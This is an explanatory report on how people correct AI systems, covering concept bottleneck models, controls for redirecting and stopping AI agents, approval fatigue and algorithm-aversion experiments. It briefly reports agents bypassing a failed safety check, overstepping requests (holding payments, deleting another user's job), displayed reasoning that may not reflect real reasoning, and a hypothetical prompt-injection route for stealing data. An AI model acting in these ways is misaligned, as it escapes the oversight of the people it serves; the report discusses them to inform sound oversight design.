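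Adding concepts can make a model harder to correct. Some models use hundreds or thousands of them, and He and colleagues consider it impractical for a person to find the ones worth changing. More concepts also make it more likely that the model gets at least one wrong. In a second benchmark by Skirzyński and colleagues, a model checks completed Sudoku boards against 27 rules, one for each row, column and block. If it misjudges each rule 1 percent of the time, independently, it makes at least one error on 1 − 0.99²⁷ ≈ 24 percent of boards. If it misjudges each rule 3 percent of the time, it makes at least one error on 56 percent of boards.

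Some systems therefore choose which concepts a person should check. In one method described by He and colleagues, the system asks for help when a concept is uncertain. In another, the model is trained to select its own questions. Uncertainty is an imperfect guide because an uncertain concept may hardly affect the result. Skirzyński and colleagues picked the concepts most likely to change the prediction. With the complete list, correcting at most one concept per robot raised accuracy from 84.5 to 91.8 percent, and correcting the rest added almost nothing.

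More checking can take more work than it saves. On clear Sudoku images, the plain bottleneck model could decide 80 percent of the boards alone while keeping its accuracy at 99 percent. When a person checked up to three rules on each remaining board, the share rose to 84 percent, and when they checked all the rules, it rose to 88.5 percent. But after subtracting the person's work, checking all the rules saved less (74.5 percent) than checking up to three (81.9 percent). The averages vary so much between runs that this difference is only suggestive.

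A designer can also remove most of the benefit of corrections without noticing. In the robot benchmark, the detector was no better than chance at recognising knees, so a designer might well make f ignore them. Doing so made the model more accurate before any corrections. But knees were also the most useful concept for a person to correct, so the gain from correcting every concept shrank from about 8 points to 1 or 2.

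### What the simulations assume

Most of these gains come from simulations in which a program inserts the true value of a concept. Skirzyński and colleagues varied the source of the corrections, using the complete list of concepts. The sources included a simulated expert that is right 80 percent of the time on every concept and a language model that looks at the picture.

| Source of corrections | None | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 | All uncertain concepts |
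|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

A corrector's overall accuracy matters less than whether they are right where the model being corrected is wrong. The expert does best with a single correction. After that, her answers increasingly replace values that were already right. The language model was also right about 80 percent of the time overall, but its answers on knees, where the detector needed the most help, were guesses. Across the complete and incomplete lists together, the expert's answers produced 42 percent of the gain that true values would give, while the language model's produced only 11 percent. With the complete list alone, the language model's answers made the results slightly worse.

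The labels themselves can make corrections look more effective than they would be in practice. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept values, so a program that fills in many true values gives the model the profile of the right species. They corrected only concepts for parts of the bird visible in the picture, but still called the results optimistic because actual birds of a species vary and experts make mistakes.

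In some newer tests, the program that makes the corrections has access to the correct answer. Cagliyan and colleagues report gains of 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points from what they call human intervention, on images from the 20 classes that their model most often got wrong. But a program, not a person, made the corrections by adding the most important phrase for the correct class to each caption. A person who already knew the correct class would not need the model. A similar test by He and colleagues used data without concept labels. A second language model with access to the correct class chose what to emphasise, remove or add, and within five such steps the system outperformed models trained on all the data.

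Such tests measure how well a model uses true and relevant information, but not whether a person would notice that a concept is wrong, know its true value and bother to change it.

### Doctors and card players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let people, rather than a program, adjust a model's concepts. In their first study, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as melanoma or as seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right on 70 percent of the images. Participants could move a slider for each concept and watch the model's answer update. Half of them also saw heat maps of the image areas the model used for each concept.

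In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack, 14 of them with a model suggesting moves. Each model read the cards from a picture, and its concepts described the player's total and the dealer's hand. In testing, one model had suggested the best move 98.9 percent of the time, and another, trained on cards of a partly different design, had done so 81.3 percent of the time. With each model, some players saw only the suggestion, some also saw the concepts, and half could change them.

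| | Dermatology | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| People who could change concepts | 12 | 52 |
| People who did | 7 | 23 |
| Interventions | 93 | 243 |
| Interventions that changed the model's result | 14 | 29 |
| Accuracy of people who intervened | 78.6% | 84.7% |
| Accuracy of everyone else | 78.0% | 83.3% |

(The paper prints the last two blackjack figures the other way round, but only this order fits its overall average of 83.6 percent.)

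Many people never touched the sliders, and a few used them a lot. Two of the doctors together made almost 60 of the 93 interventions. The doctors with heat maps made only 11. Among the card players, about two thirds of the interventions involved the less accurate model, which had more errors to correct.

The doctors agreed with the model 81.8 percent of the time on images where they changed nothing. Where they intervened, they agreed with its original answer 65.6 percent of the time, a significant difference (p = 0.03). Furby and colleagues conclude that interventions brought the doctors' trust closer to the model's real accuracy of 70 percent. But the doctors chose when to intervene, and they may have moved the sliders because they already disagreed with the model. Even if they agreed with the model about as often as it was right, they may not have agreed with it on the images it got right.

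The card players agreed with the model in 86.7 percent of moves when they intervened and 77.1 percent when they didn't. This comparison is biased in favor of interventions because it counts agreement with either the original suggestion or a later one, and someone who tries several settings has more suggestions to agree with. It is fairer to consider only the moves with interventions, where agreement rose from 76.7 percent with the first suggestion to 83.3 percent with the last. Furby and colleagues found a significant increase in agreement (p = 0.041), but they warn that such an increase can be a sign of too much trust.

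Neither group became significantly more accurate by intervening. The p-value was 0.46 for the doctors. For the card players, it was 0.27 compared with people who had no sliders and 0.195 compared with people who had sliders but didn't use them. Seeing the concepts did make the players more accurate than seeing the suggestion alone (p = 0.042). These tests are one-tailed, and the paper reports about ten of them without mentioning a correction for multiple comparisons, so the results just below 0.05 are weak evidence.

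Interventions may have helped when the model made more mistakes. Among players without heat maps who used the less accurate model, those who intervened scored 84.3 percent, while those who could have but didn't scored 75.7 percent. With the accurate model, those who intervened scored lower, at 83.8 percent compared with 86.6 percent. Each comparison splits a group of only 13 people in two, so a few good players could account for the difference.

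### Why better concepts did not give better results

In most groups, people's changes made the concepts more accurate, but the model's results mostly did not improve. Furby and colleagues suspect that people and models rely on different concepts. A doctor may correct "scale" because it matters to her diagnosis, but if it has little weight in f, the answer stays the same. Few interventions changed a result (14 of 93 and 29 of 243), which fits this explanation. In blackjack, some people may also have used a different strategy from the one the model had learned.

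Another possible explanation, suggested by the small case with the deposit and the letter, is that people made partial corrections, which can spoil a result that was right by luck. They changed two or three concepts per case on average. Leakage could have the same effect, because changing a slider erases any other information its value carried. We can't distinguish these explanations from the two studies.

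Furby and colleagues classified 45 of the doctors' 93 interventions and 160 of the players' 243 as adjustments rather than corrections. In an adjustment, someone set an intermediate value or changed the same concept repeatedly, often to see how the model would react. The accurate blackjack model had gotten 99.8 percent of the concepts right in testing, so nearly any change a player left in place would have been a mistake.

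Interventions may still be useful despite the lack of a significant gain. With 12 doctors and ten images each, a difference of a few points would be hard to detect, and by the paper's averages the interventions covered only about 32 of the 120 images. The doctors had one photograph per case, without the patient history they would normally have. Blackjack has fixed rules and an optimal strategy, unlike most decisions for which someone would want a second opinion.

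### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, add that the sliders were confusing, because concepts such as "the dealer has a ten" are either true or false. They also object that Furby and colleagues had no group that worked without a model's help. Their own two studies, with 705 participants, included such a group and used on-off buttons and only six concepts. In one study, people tried to spot fraudulent emails, and in the other they tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each participant judged ten items, two of which the model got wrong.

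| Accuracy of people with | No help | Result only | Concepts shown | Concepts changeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

Letting participants change the concepts added at most one point over only showing them. Roughly a third of the people who had the buttons never used them. The others changed wrong concepts more often than right ones, but left most of the wrong ones unchanged. In the sparrow task, participants changed 33 percent of the wrong concepts and 5 percent of the right ones. In the email task, they changed 22 and 9 percent. Simulating interventions by setting every concept to its true value is equivalent to changing 100 percent of the wrong concepts and none of the right ones.

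With the sparrows, people were right 88 percent of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79 percent when they changed none. With the emails, the figures were nearly the same (82 and 83 percent). A likely reason is that anyone can see whether a sparrow has a striped chest, while whether an email creates "time pressure" is a matter of opinion. The study also used only sparrow pictures in which every concept was visible, with labels checked by hand, which would be impractical in most real applications.

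When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never used the buttons, accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86 percent, significantly above the 79 percent of people who saw only the result (p = 0.049). This exclusion removes the least engaged people from only one group. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no comparable difference for the emails, so motivation can't fully explain the gain. This is only partly convincing, because extra effort may improve accuracy more with unfamiliar birds than with emails.

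People who used the buttons were less inclined to agree that the system could outperform a novice than people who saw only the result. They may have lost some confidence in the system after seeing how often it got a plainly visible feature wrong.

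## How can people redirect an AI agent while it works?

An AI agent acts while it works, so even a correct intervention can come too late. This differs from a concept bottleneck model, which only computes a result that has no effect until somebody uses it.

### One task, from instruction to side effects

Suppose the benefits office gives an agent access to its case files, email and payment system. The caseworker types "Ask the applicants with unexplained deposits for proof", and the agent produces a plan:

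1. Find every file in which u is at least 0.5.
2. Write a letter that asks for proof within three days.
3. Email the letter to each applicant.
4. Hold each applicant's payments until the proof arrives.

The caseworker didn't ask for step 4, and the office's rule is to hold payments only when u is at least 0.7. If the agent waits for her to read the plan, she can delete that step and change three days to 30.

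She can next intervene when the agent makes a tool call, a request to another program to do one specific thing. A call to the email program contains parameters such as the recipient, the text and the deadline. She can change a parameter or reject the call. Changing the deadline corrects this letter, but corrects the others only if the agent applies the change to them too.

Rejecting a tool call overrides one action but leaves the plan to hold payments unchanged, so an agent that can't use the payment system might email the payments department instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case in which Claude Code, the company's programming agent, retried a command that had failed a safety check, using an option that skipped the check. Giving the agent a reason for the rejection therefore helps. Another agent, told to "cancel my job", picked the computing job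 with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. Correcting one parameter would have fixed that call.

Now suppose the caseworker approves the plan without reading it. The agent finds 300 applicants, and every two seconds it sends one of them the letter and then places the hold. She notices after a minute, when 30 people have received the letter and lost access to their payments. She can redirect the agent with a new instruction, pause it while she thinks, or stop it.

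| When she acts | What she can do | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | Edit the plan | all 300 applicants |
| At the first email | Change the deadline or reject the call | the first applicant, and the others if the agent carries the change over |
| After one minute | Redirect, pause or stop the agent | the remaining 270 |
| Afterwards | Release the holds and send a second letter | the first 30, in part |

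### What current products offer

Developers have built controls for most of these points. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) compares several of them in the companion report on managing AI agents. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject a tool call, and a configurable policy determines which calls need a decision. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can request a simple confirmation or hand control back to the person, who changes the parameters or adds information before the action runs.

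The option to edit is useful when an action is nearly right. If the caseworker could only approve or reject the letter, they would have to reject it and hope that the agent's next version had a better deadline.

OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and declined some high-risk tasks. On sensitive sites such as email, its "watch mode" required the person to supervise actively. Watch mode can keep someone at the screen, but the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cites suggest that the person may not stay attentive.

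Other designs limit an agent without ending its work. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework has a "containment ladder" that first slows down tool calls, then isolates sensitive resources, and in critical cases shuts the agent down for good. If the office had limited its agent to ten applicants a minute, ten people would have received a wrong letter by the time the caseworker noticed, instead of 30. Isolating the payment system would have prevented the remaining holds, but the agent would have kept sending letters.

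### Stopping an agent from outside

A stop button can send the agent a message asking it to stop, or it can make the surrounding software refuse to carry out any more of its calls. The message works only if the agent reads it, understands it and complies. Casper and Mindermann recommend the second design, which keeps the stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning. (Whether a system might have reason to avoid being stopped is a separate question.)

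Several organisations have adopted the same principle. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends that kill switches for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, run on a separate layer that the agent can't tamper with. Huawei forbids agents on its HarmonyOS operating system from disabling the "back" key or the function that ends a program, because that could trap a user in the agent's screens. An external stop must also reach any helper agents and commands already running, or they will keep running after the agent that started them has stopped.

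Even a perfect stop only prevents further actions. The first 30 letters are in people's inboxes, where the office can't delete them. It can release the 30 holds, but releasing a hold in the afternoon doesn't undo a rent payment missed that morning.

Stopping halfway can also be worse than finishing. If the agent had placed all 300 holds before sending any letters, stopping it between the two steps would have left 300 people without money or an explanation. Google Cloud has proposed "agent undo stacks", which, as Casper and Mindermann explain, bundle an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. The office could bundle each hold with its letter, but software could reverse only the hold; for the letter, it could at most send a correction.

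People can undo an agent's changes only if somebody saved the earlier values first. Restoring a whole database could also erase corrections colleagues have made since. Casper and Mindermann make whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for reversing its effects, whether that is the organisation using the agent, the company hosting it, or both.

The agent's memory may need correcting too. If the agent has stored a note that it should hold payments whenever it asks for proof, it may make the same mistake next month. Deleting the note would be a reconfiguration. Casper and Mindermann advise developers to save checkpoints of an agent's memory so that people can restore an earlier version.

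### Do people improve an agent's plan by editing it?

Editing the plan is the only control in the example that helps all 300 applicants, but it works only if people find the mistakes. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a program that displays a plan as a diagram. Each box is a subtask for one of four specialised agents (code, mathematics, web search and common sense), and arrows show which subtasks use the results of others.

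Thirteen people from an industry research lab each received eight questions with plans that could contain errors. One question was how far apart the birthplaces of two basketball players are. Participants had to repair each plan and get the right answer. For four questions, they had basic tools for commenting on the whole plan in words or editing single boxes and arrows by hand. For the other four, they could also comment on a selected part of the plan, or merge and split boxes, with a language model's help if they wanted it.

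| Average | Basic tools | With the additional tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71% | 63% |
| Plan quality (out of 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per task | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Mental effort of editing the diagram (out of 7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The additional tools made editing feel easier but didn't improve the results. The study doesn't show that they did harm either, because the numbers of correct answers differed by only four (37 against 33, out of 52 tasks in each column).

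Participants using the basic tools found that editing by hand matched their intentions better than commenting in words (6.4 versus 5.6 out of 7), but took slightly more effort. Most used words for large changes and then repaired details by hand. Ten of the 13 preferred to check the plan before running it, while the others ran it early and used the failures to find what to fix. As they got tired, participants checked less and began to accept answers that merely looked plausible.

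He and colleagues wanted to improve on systems that show people only the final answer. But participants could edit the plan in both conditions, so the experiment can't show whether editing a plan works better than correcting the answer. The participants were also experienced users of language models, so a caseworker might find the diagrams harder than they did.

A second test measured how well a language model changes a plan when a person asks it to. The researchers damaged 200 correct plans in various ways to make 1,150 faulty ones, then told the model how to repair each. They also ran the repaired plans for the arithmetic problems. These runs gave the right answer 84 percent of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, 55 percent when it saw and rewrote only the selected part, and 66 percent when it rewrote only that part but could read the rest.

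The size of the gap depended on the type of repair. For rewording a step, rewriting only the selected part worked slightly more often than rewriting the whole plan (90 percent of runs against 86 percent). For adding a missing step, rewriting only the selected part worked in 13 percent of runs, compared with 86 percent for rewriting the whole plan, probably because a new step often needs connections to parts of the plan that the model wasn't allowed to change.

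Participants saw commenting on the whole plan as a gamble, because the model might spoil parts that were already right. In the test, however, whole-plan rewriting left at least 97 percent of the other steps unchanged for every type of repair. The test instructions named the exact steps to change, though, and a vaguer request could do more damage. The prototype used GPT-4o, now an old model. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes in rewriting, but that wouldn't solve the problem of tired people who stop checking.

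People can also steer a plan by changing its goals instead of its steps. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), 131 people planned a family's afternoon by choosing from 19 possible goals, many of which conflicted. A conventional planning program worked out the steps, and participants could ask why certain goals didn't fit together. Each goal was worth points, and the best possible plan scored 27.

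One group asked questions from a fixed list, and the other could ask in its own words and got answers from a language model. The second group found the explanations more helpful, but its scores weren't significantly different (20.8 against 20.5). As in the study by He and colleagues, people preferred the richer way of steering without producing clearly better plans. Fouilhé and colleagues had no group without explanations, so their study compares two forms of conversation but doesn't show whether having one helps.

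### Editing what an agent appears to be thinking

Many agents also display text that looks like their reasoning. Suppose the caseworker reads "These applicants have not explained their deposits, so I should hold their payments" and deletes the second half of the sentence. Call the displayed reasoning r, everything else the agent has to work with x, and its next action a. If

a = h(x, r)

then her edit can change the action. But if the action really depends only on x, as in a = h(x), the sentence merely accompanies it, and deleting it changes nothing. For example, x might include an old office manual that says to hold payments while waiting for proof. The agent could then place the holds with or without the sentence.

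Casper and Mindermann cite research by Anthropic suggesting that the reasoning a model displays doesn't always reflect the reasoning it uses. The caseworker therefore can't assume that correcting the text will correct the agent. The text may still be useful as a warning that the agent may be about to hold payments.

She could test it by running the agent repeatedly in a copy of the office's systems, with and without the sentence. If the agent places holds in 18 of 20 runs with the sentence and 17 of 20 without it, the sentence has little effect. If it places holds in only 2 of 20 runs without the sentence, the sentence is a useful place to intervene, at least in that situation. One run of each kind wouldn't be enough, because an agent can act differently across runs with identical instructions.

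An agent's explanations can also mislead whoever checks its actions. For Claude Code's "auto mode", Anthropic built a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead. The developers hide the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision, and they also hide the results of tool calls. When they included both, the classifier got worse at recognising actions that went beyond the user's request. People might be misled in the same way, though the test didn't involve people.

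Designers can avoid much of the uncertainty by letting people edit something that the next step must use. *Interpretable Context Methodology* (Van Clief and McDermott, 2026) organises an agent's work as a series of folders. In one workflow, the agent writes its research to a text file, reads that file to write a script, and reads the script to produce an animation. A person can edit each file before the next stage begins.

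Information can bypass the edited file, as it can through the side channel in a concept bottleneck model. If the stage that writes the script also reads the original sources, it can bring back a claim that the person deleted from the research file. Van Clief and McDermott address this problem by giving each stage a list of the files it should load, and people can read and change that list.

Of 33 people who used such workflows, 30 said they edited most at the first and last stages and little in between. Their early edits set the direction, and their late edits were more like tracing where something had gone wrong. Van Clief and McDermott gathered these accounts in conversations with members of an invite-only community and didn't measure the edits. If the pattern holds more widely, spreading checkpoints evenly over a task would be a mistake.

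### How people's control changes with experience

The largest body of data on how people supervise agents comes from Claude Code. By default, it asks for permission before it changes a file or runs a command, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes as users gain experience.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
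|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The first row compares users who have had fewer than 50 sessions to users who have reached 750. In the second row, the newer users have had about ten sessions.

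Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but differently. They monitor the agent as it works instead of approving its actions in advance, so they have to interrupt it when it does something wrong.

The numbers fit this account, but they don't show that experienced users catch as many mistakes. Interrupting the agent is different from rejecting a permission request, so a rise in one doesn't establish whether people correct the agent more often overall. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more interruptions. People who trusted the agent from the start may be more likely to stay for 750 sessions, which would raise the rate of automatic approval even if nobody changed their habits.

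People interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent of cases. Some of this was private information that the agent could not have worked out by reasoning for longer. In another 17 percent, people interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The agent also stops on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of these stops). On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions mean people don't have to notice every problem, but an agent, like Waymo's cars, won't ask about a mistake it makes confidently.

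Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how much people delegate in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. A language model classified the decisions and attributed about 70 percent of the planning decisions to people, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

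The agent did more per instruction for people who knew more about the task, taking about 12 actions for experts and five for novices. Among sessions that hit errors or other difficulties, 15 percent of experts' sessions and 4 percent of novices' ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19 percent of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work, but the same model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, so a session that went smoothly might have made its user look more expert.

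### Approval fatigue

If an agent needs permission for every action, people may stop reading the requests. This is approval fatigue, a form of automation bias that the design encourages. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission requests.

The 93 percent approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. If five of every 1,000 proposed actions are harmful, someone who studies each request and rejects only those five accepts 99.5 percent, close to the 100 percent accepted by someone who clicks without reading. Telling them apart requires knowing whether people reject the harmful actions in particular. Fatigue is still a reasonable worry, and Casper and Mindermann report that both Perplexity and Anthropic call it a core weakness of approval. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit it by flooding people with requests or showing them harmless-looking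 summaries.

In auto mode, a classifier replaces most user approvals. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the user's project without one, because the user can review those edits later. The classifier checks other actions, such as running commands. If it blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the agent stops and asks the user.

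In tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

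Anthropic considers auto mode much safer than no checks and possibly worse than careful human approval of every action. The tests didn't compare it with approvals by tired people, which is the comparison that matters in practice.

Newer models do well against deliberate attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack the agent. Willison (2026) reports an evaluation in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. He suggests that an attack might still work if the instructions for a piece of software told the agent to download files before running the tests, and the program it used to download them secretly stole data. A person asked to approve the download could easily miss the problem too, because the download looks like part of the job.

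### Fewer checks in better places

One reason to have fewer checks is that a person can spend longer on each. If a task has 300 actions and she spends five seconds on each, the review takes 25 minutes, and she doesn't have time to examine any action properly. If only six of the actions could do serious harm, she could spend the same 25 minutes on those and have more than four minutes for each.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a sample of almost a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, Anthropic classified only 0.8 percent as irreversible. That is still about 8,000 calls, and a reversible action can do lasting harm if nobody notices it. Anthropic also used a language model to classify the calls, based on each call's context but not its consequences.

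Singapore's guidelines for agents, as Casper and Mindermann summarise them, call for human approval at significant checkpoints, including high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. But a harmless-looking step can determine what a later one does. In the benefits office, the agent's first step only searches the files, so few systems would require approval for it. Yet searching for u of at least 0.5 instead of 0.7 affects who gets a letter. A check on the emails would catch this only if the screen showed how the agent had chosen the 300 recipients. If it showed only the text of the letter, the caseworker could approve it without noticing that it was going to the wrong people.

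Some decisions don't need a checkpoint if the office limits the agent's access in advance. An agent without permission to hold payments can't carry out step 4, whether or not anyone reads the plan. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, consider permissions indispensable for human control but think conventional ones don't suit agents that act by themselves. They propose studying what influences people's decisions about permissions and training software to make those decisions for them. People would then get far fewer requests, but the software could miss an unusual case in which a person would have decided differently.

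Another proposal is to relax the checks as an agent proves reliable. This makes sense if its new tasks resemble the old ones. A hundred good letters about missing forms are weak evidence that the agent should handle payments.

Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require human approval of every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants the rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells such agents and benefits when they need fewer interruptions, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. A stronger objection is that the ability to intervene is harder to inspect than a record of approvals, even though that record may show only that someone clicked a button.

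The data also come mainly from programming, where people can run tests and usually restore an earlier version of the code. Anthropic acknowledges that supervision may develop differently where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The benefits office can't run a test to see whether a letter went to the right person, and it can't take the letter back. Until it has other ways to catch such mistakes, it has more reason than a programmer to require approval before the agent sends anything.

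## Do people decide better by adjusting the result or by adding what the system lacks?

Suppose the benefits office also uses a model to forecast weekly applications so that it can schedule enough staff. The model predicts 200 for next week, but the manager knows that a local factory will close on Monday, which isn't in the model's data. She could type 240 over the 200, which would be an override. If the software has a field for such events, she could instead enter the closure and let the model calculate a new forecast, which would be an intervention.

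It isn't obvious whether people decide better by adjusting a system's result or by adding what the system lacks. Some experiments on the question measure acceptance, meaning whether people are willing to use a system at all, while others measure accuracy, meaning how close the final forecasts or decisions come to the truth. A design can raise acceptance while lowering accuracy, or the reverse.

### A little control goes a long way

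Many people avoid an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes, even when it makes fewer than they do. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey) tested whether people would be more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts.

In their first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory used nine facts about each of 20 high-school students to estimate the students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model used the same nine facts, and participants learned that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants then chose, once for all 20 students, whether to be paid based on the model's estimates or on their own, made without seeing the model's. The researchers varied how much people who chose the model could change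 its estimates.

In the second experiment, 1,040 people online ranked US states by their number of departing air passengers. The third, with 816 people online, returned to the mathematics test and varied the size of the permitted change.

| Share of people who chose the model | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 32% | 47% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 77% | not tested |
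| Small changes to every forecast | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 71% (up to 10), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) |

Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could move its estimates by up to 2 percentiles as when they could move them by up to 10. The published version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) concludes that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more control. On average, people who could move the estimates by 10 percentiles moved them by only 5, and those who could move them by 2 moved them by only 1.3.

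People who could make small changes also made smaller errors on average, though in the second experiment the difference was only marginally significant. The main reason was that more of them used the model, which does not mean that their changes were good. A small calculation with invented errors shows how the two can come apart. Suppose people are off by 28 percentiles on their own, the model is off by 18, and people who adjust the model make it slightly worse, at 19. With the acceptance rates from the first experiment, the average errors are

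no changes allowed: 0.32 × 18 + 0.68 × 28 = 24.8

small changes allowed: 0.76 × 19 + 0.24 × 28 = 21.2

The whole gain comes from people who would otherwise have ignored the model. In an office that runs every file through a model, nobody can ignore it, so the same adjustments would raise the error from 18 to 19.

Larger changes can cancel the gain. In the second experiment, people who could freely change ten forecasts chose the model far more often than people who couldn't change any, but they were no more accurate, partly because some changed its forecasts a lot. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the size of each change instead of the number of changes. This is good advice when nobody knows more than the model, as in these experiments. But a limit of 10 would prevent a manager who knows the factory is closing that week from fully correcting the forecast, because the manager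 would have to submit 210.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. When people could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 74 percent chose to use it, compared with 51 percent when they couldn't adjust them. The average error was 128 bicycles for people who couldn't adjust the predictions, 110 for those who could adjust them by up to 50, and 100 for a third group that saw every prediction and could change it freely. The model's own average error was about 80, lower than that of any group. Still, 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions, so some people can improve on a model when they see its answer first.

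### Control over the outcome or over the process

Changing a model's predictions is a form of outcome control. Process control is influence over how the model works, such as which data it uses. If people mainly want a say, process control might lead them to accept the model without letting them make individual forecasts worse.

In March 2021, researchers at Ostfalia University of Applied Sciences in Germany compared the two approaches with 157 students, who forecast a share price ten times. Four factors and a random element determined the price. Each student chose once between their own forecasts and those of a computer model they knew was imperfect. Some of those who chose the model could change each forecast by up to €5. Others could decide, once, how much weight the model gave to investor mood, one of the four factors.

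| Influence on the model | Chose the model | Average error of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | €16.18 |
| Changing each forecast | 69% | €15.14 |
| Setting the weight of one factor | 58% | €15.15 |

Compared with having no influence, being able to change the forecasts raised acceptance of the model significantly (p = 0.010), but being able to set the weight did not (p = 0.144). The researchers concluded that people want the final say over results. The samples are too small to establish that. Of the students who could change the forecasts, 36 of 52 chose to use the model, compared with 31 of 53 who could set the weight, and a standard test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.25. The students also knew that the factor they could reweight had only a moderate effect on the price, so reweighting it may have seemed hardly worthwhile. The two groups were equally accurate.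 Students who changed the model's forecasts made them slightly worse, but more students in that group used the model.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, ran a similar comparison with people recruited online through MTurk and Prolific. Letting people choose the learning algorithm reduced their aversion, but letting them change which inputs it used did not. People with both process and outcome control were no more willing to use the model than people with only one. The study only partly replicated the benefit of outcome control, and a workshop version, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, discusses how hard it is to replicate such studies with online workers. Bohlen and colleagues did replicate the benefit, so it is probably real, but its size may depend on the task and the participants.

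According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), which reviews earlier research, people who can choose a forecasting model or its settings may be more satisfied and make fewer adjustments afterwards. They don't always pick the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst.

Both comparisons seem to favour changing results over changing inputs, but neither tested a case like that of the manager and the factory closure. The participants chose settings for a whole series of forecasts, which is closer to a reconfiguration than to an intervention, and they could not supply a fact about a particular case that the model lacked.

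### Adjusting without knowing more

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured acceptance and accuracy in the same experiment. They gave the mathematics-test task to 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students. Participants chose to receive estimates from either a model or another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimates unchanged, while the other could adjust them without limit.

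People who could adjust the model's estimates chose to use it more often than people who couldn't (73 percent versus 66 percent). They were also more confident in the estimates they submitted. But those estimates were slightly less accurate, off by an average of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4 for the other group (p = 0.04).

A loss of 0.6 percentiles is small. It is more worrying that people changed the worst estimates less often and by less than the others, when a person who is there to catch large mistakes should do the opposite. The people who were free to adjust did so 63 percent of the time, so they weren't just clicking through. But they changed 60 percent of the worst estimates, those off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64 percent of the rest. When they did change an estimate, they moved the worst ones by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3.

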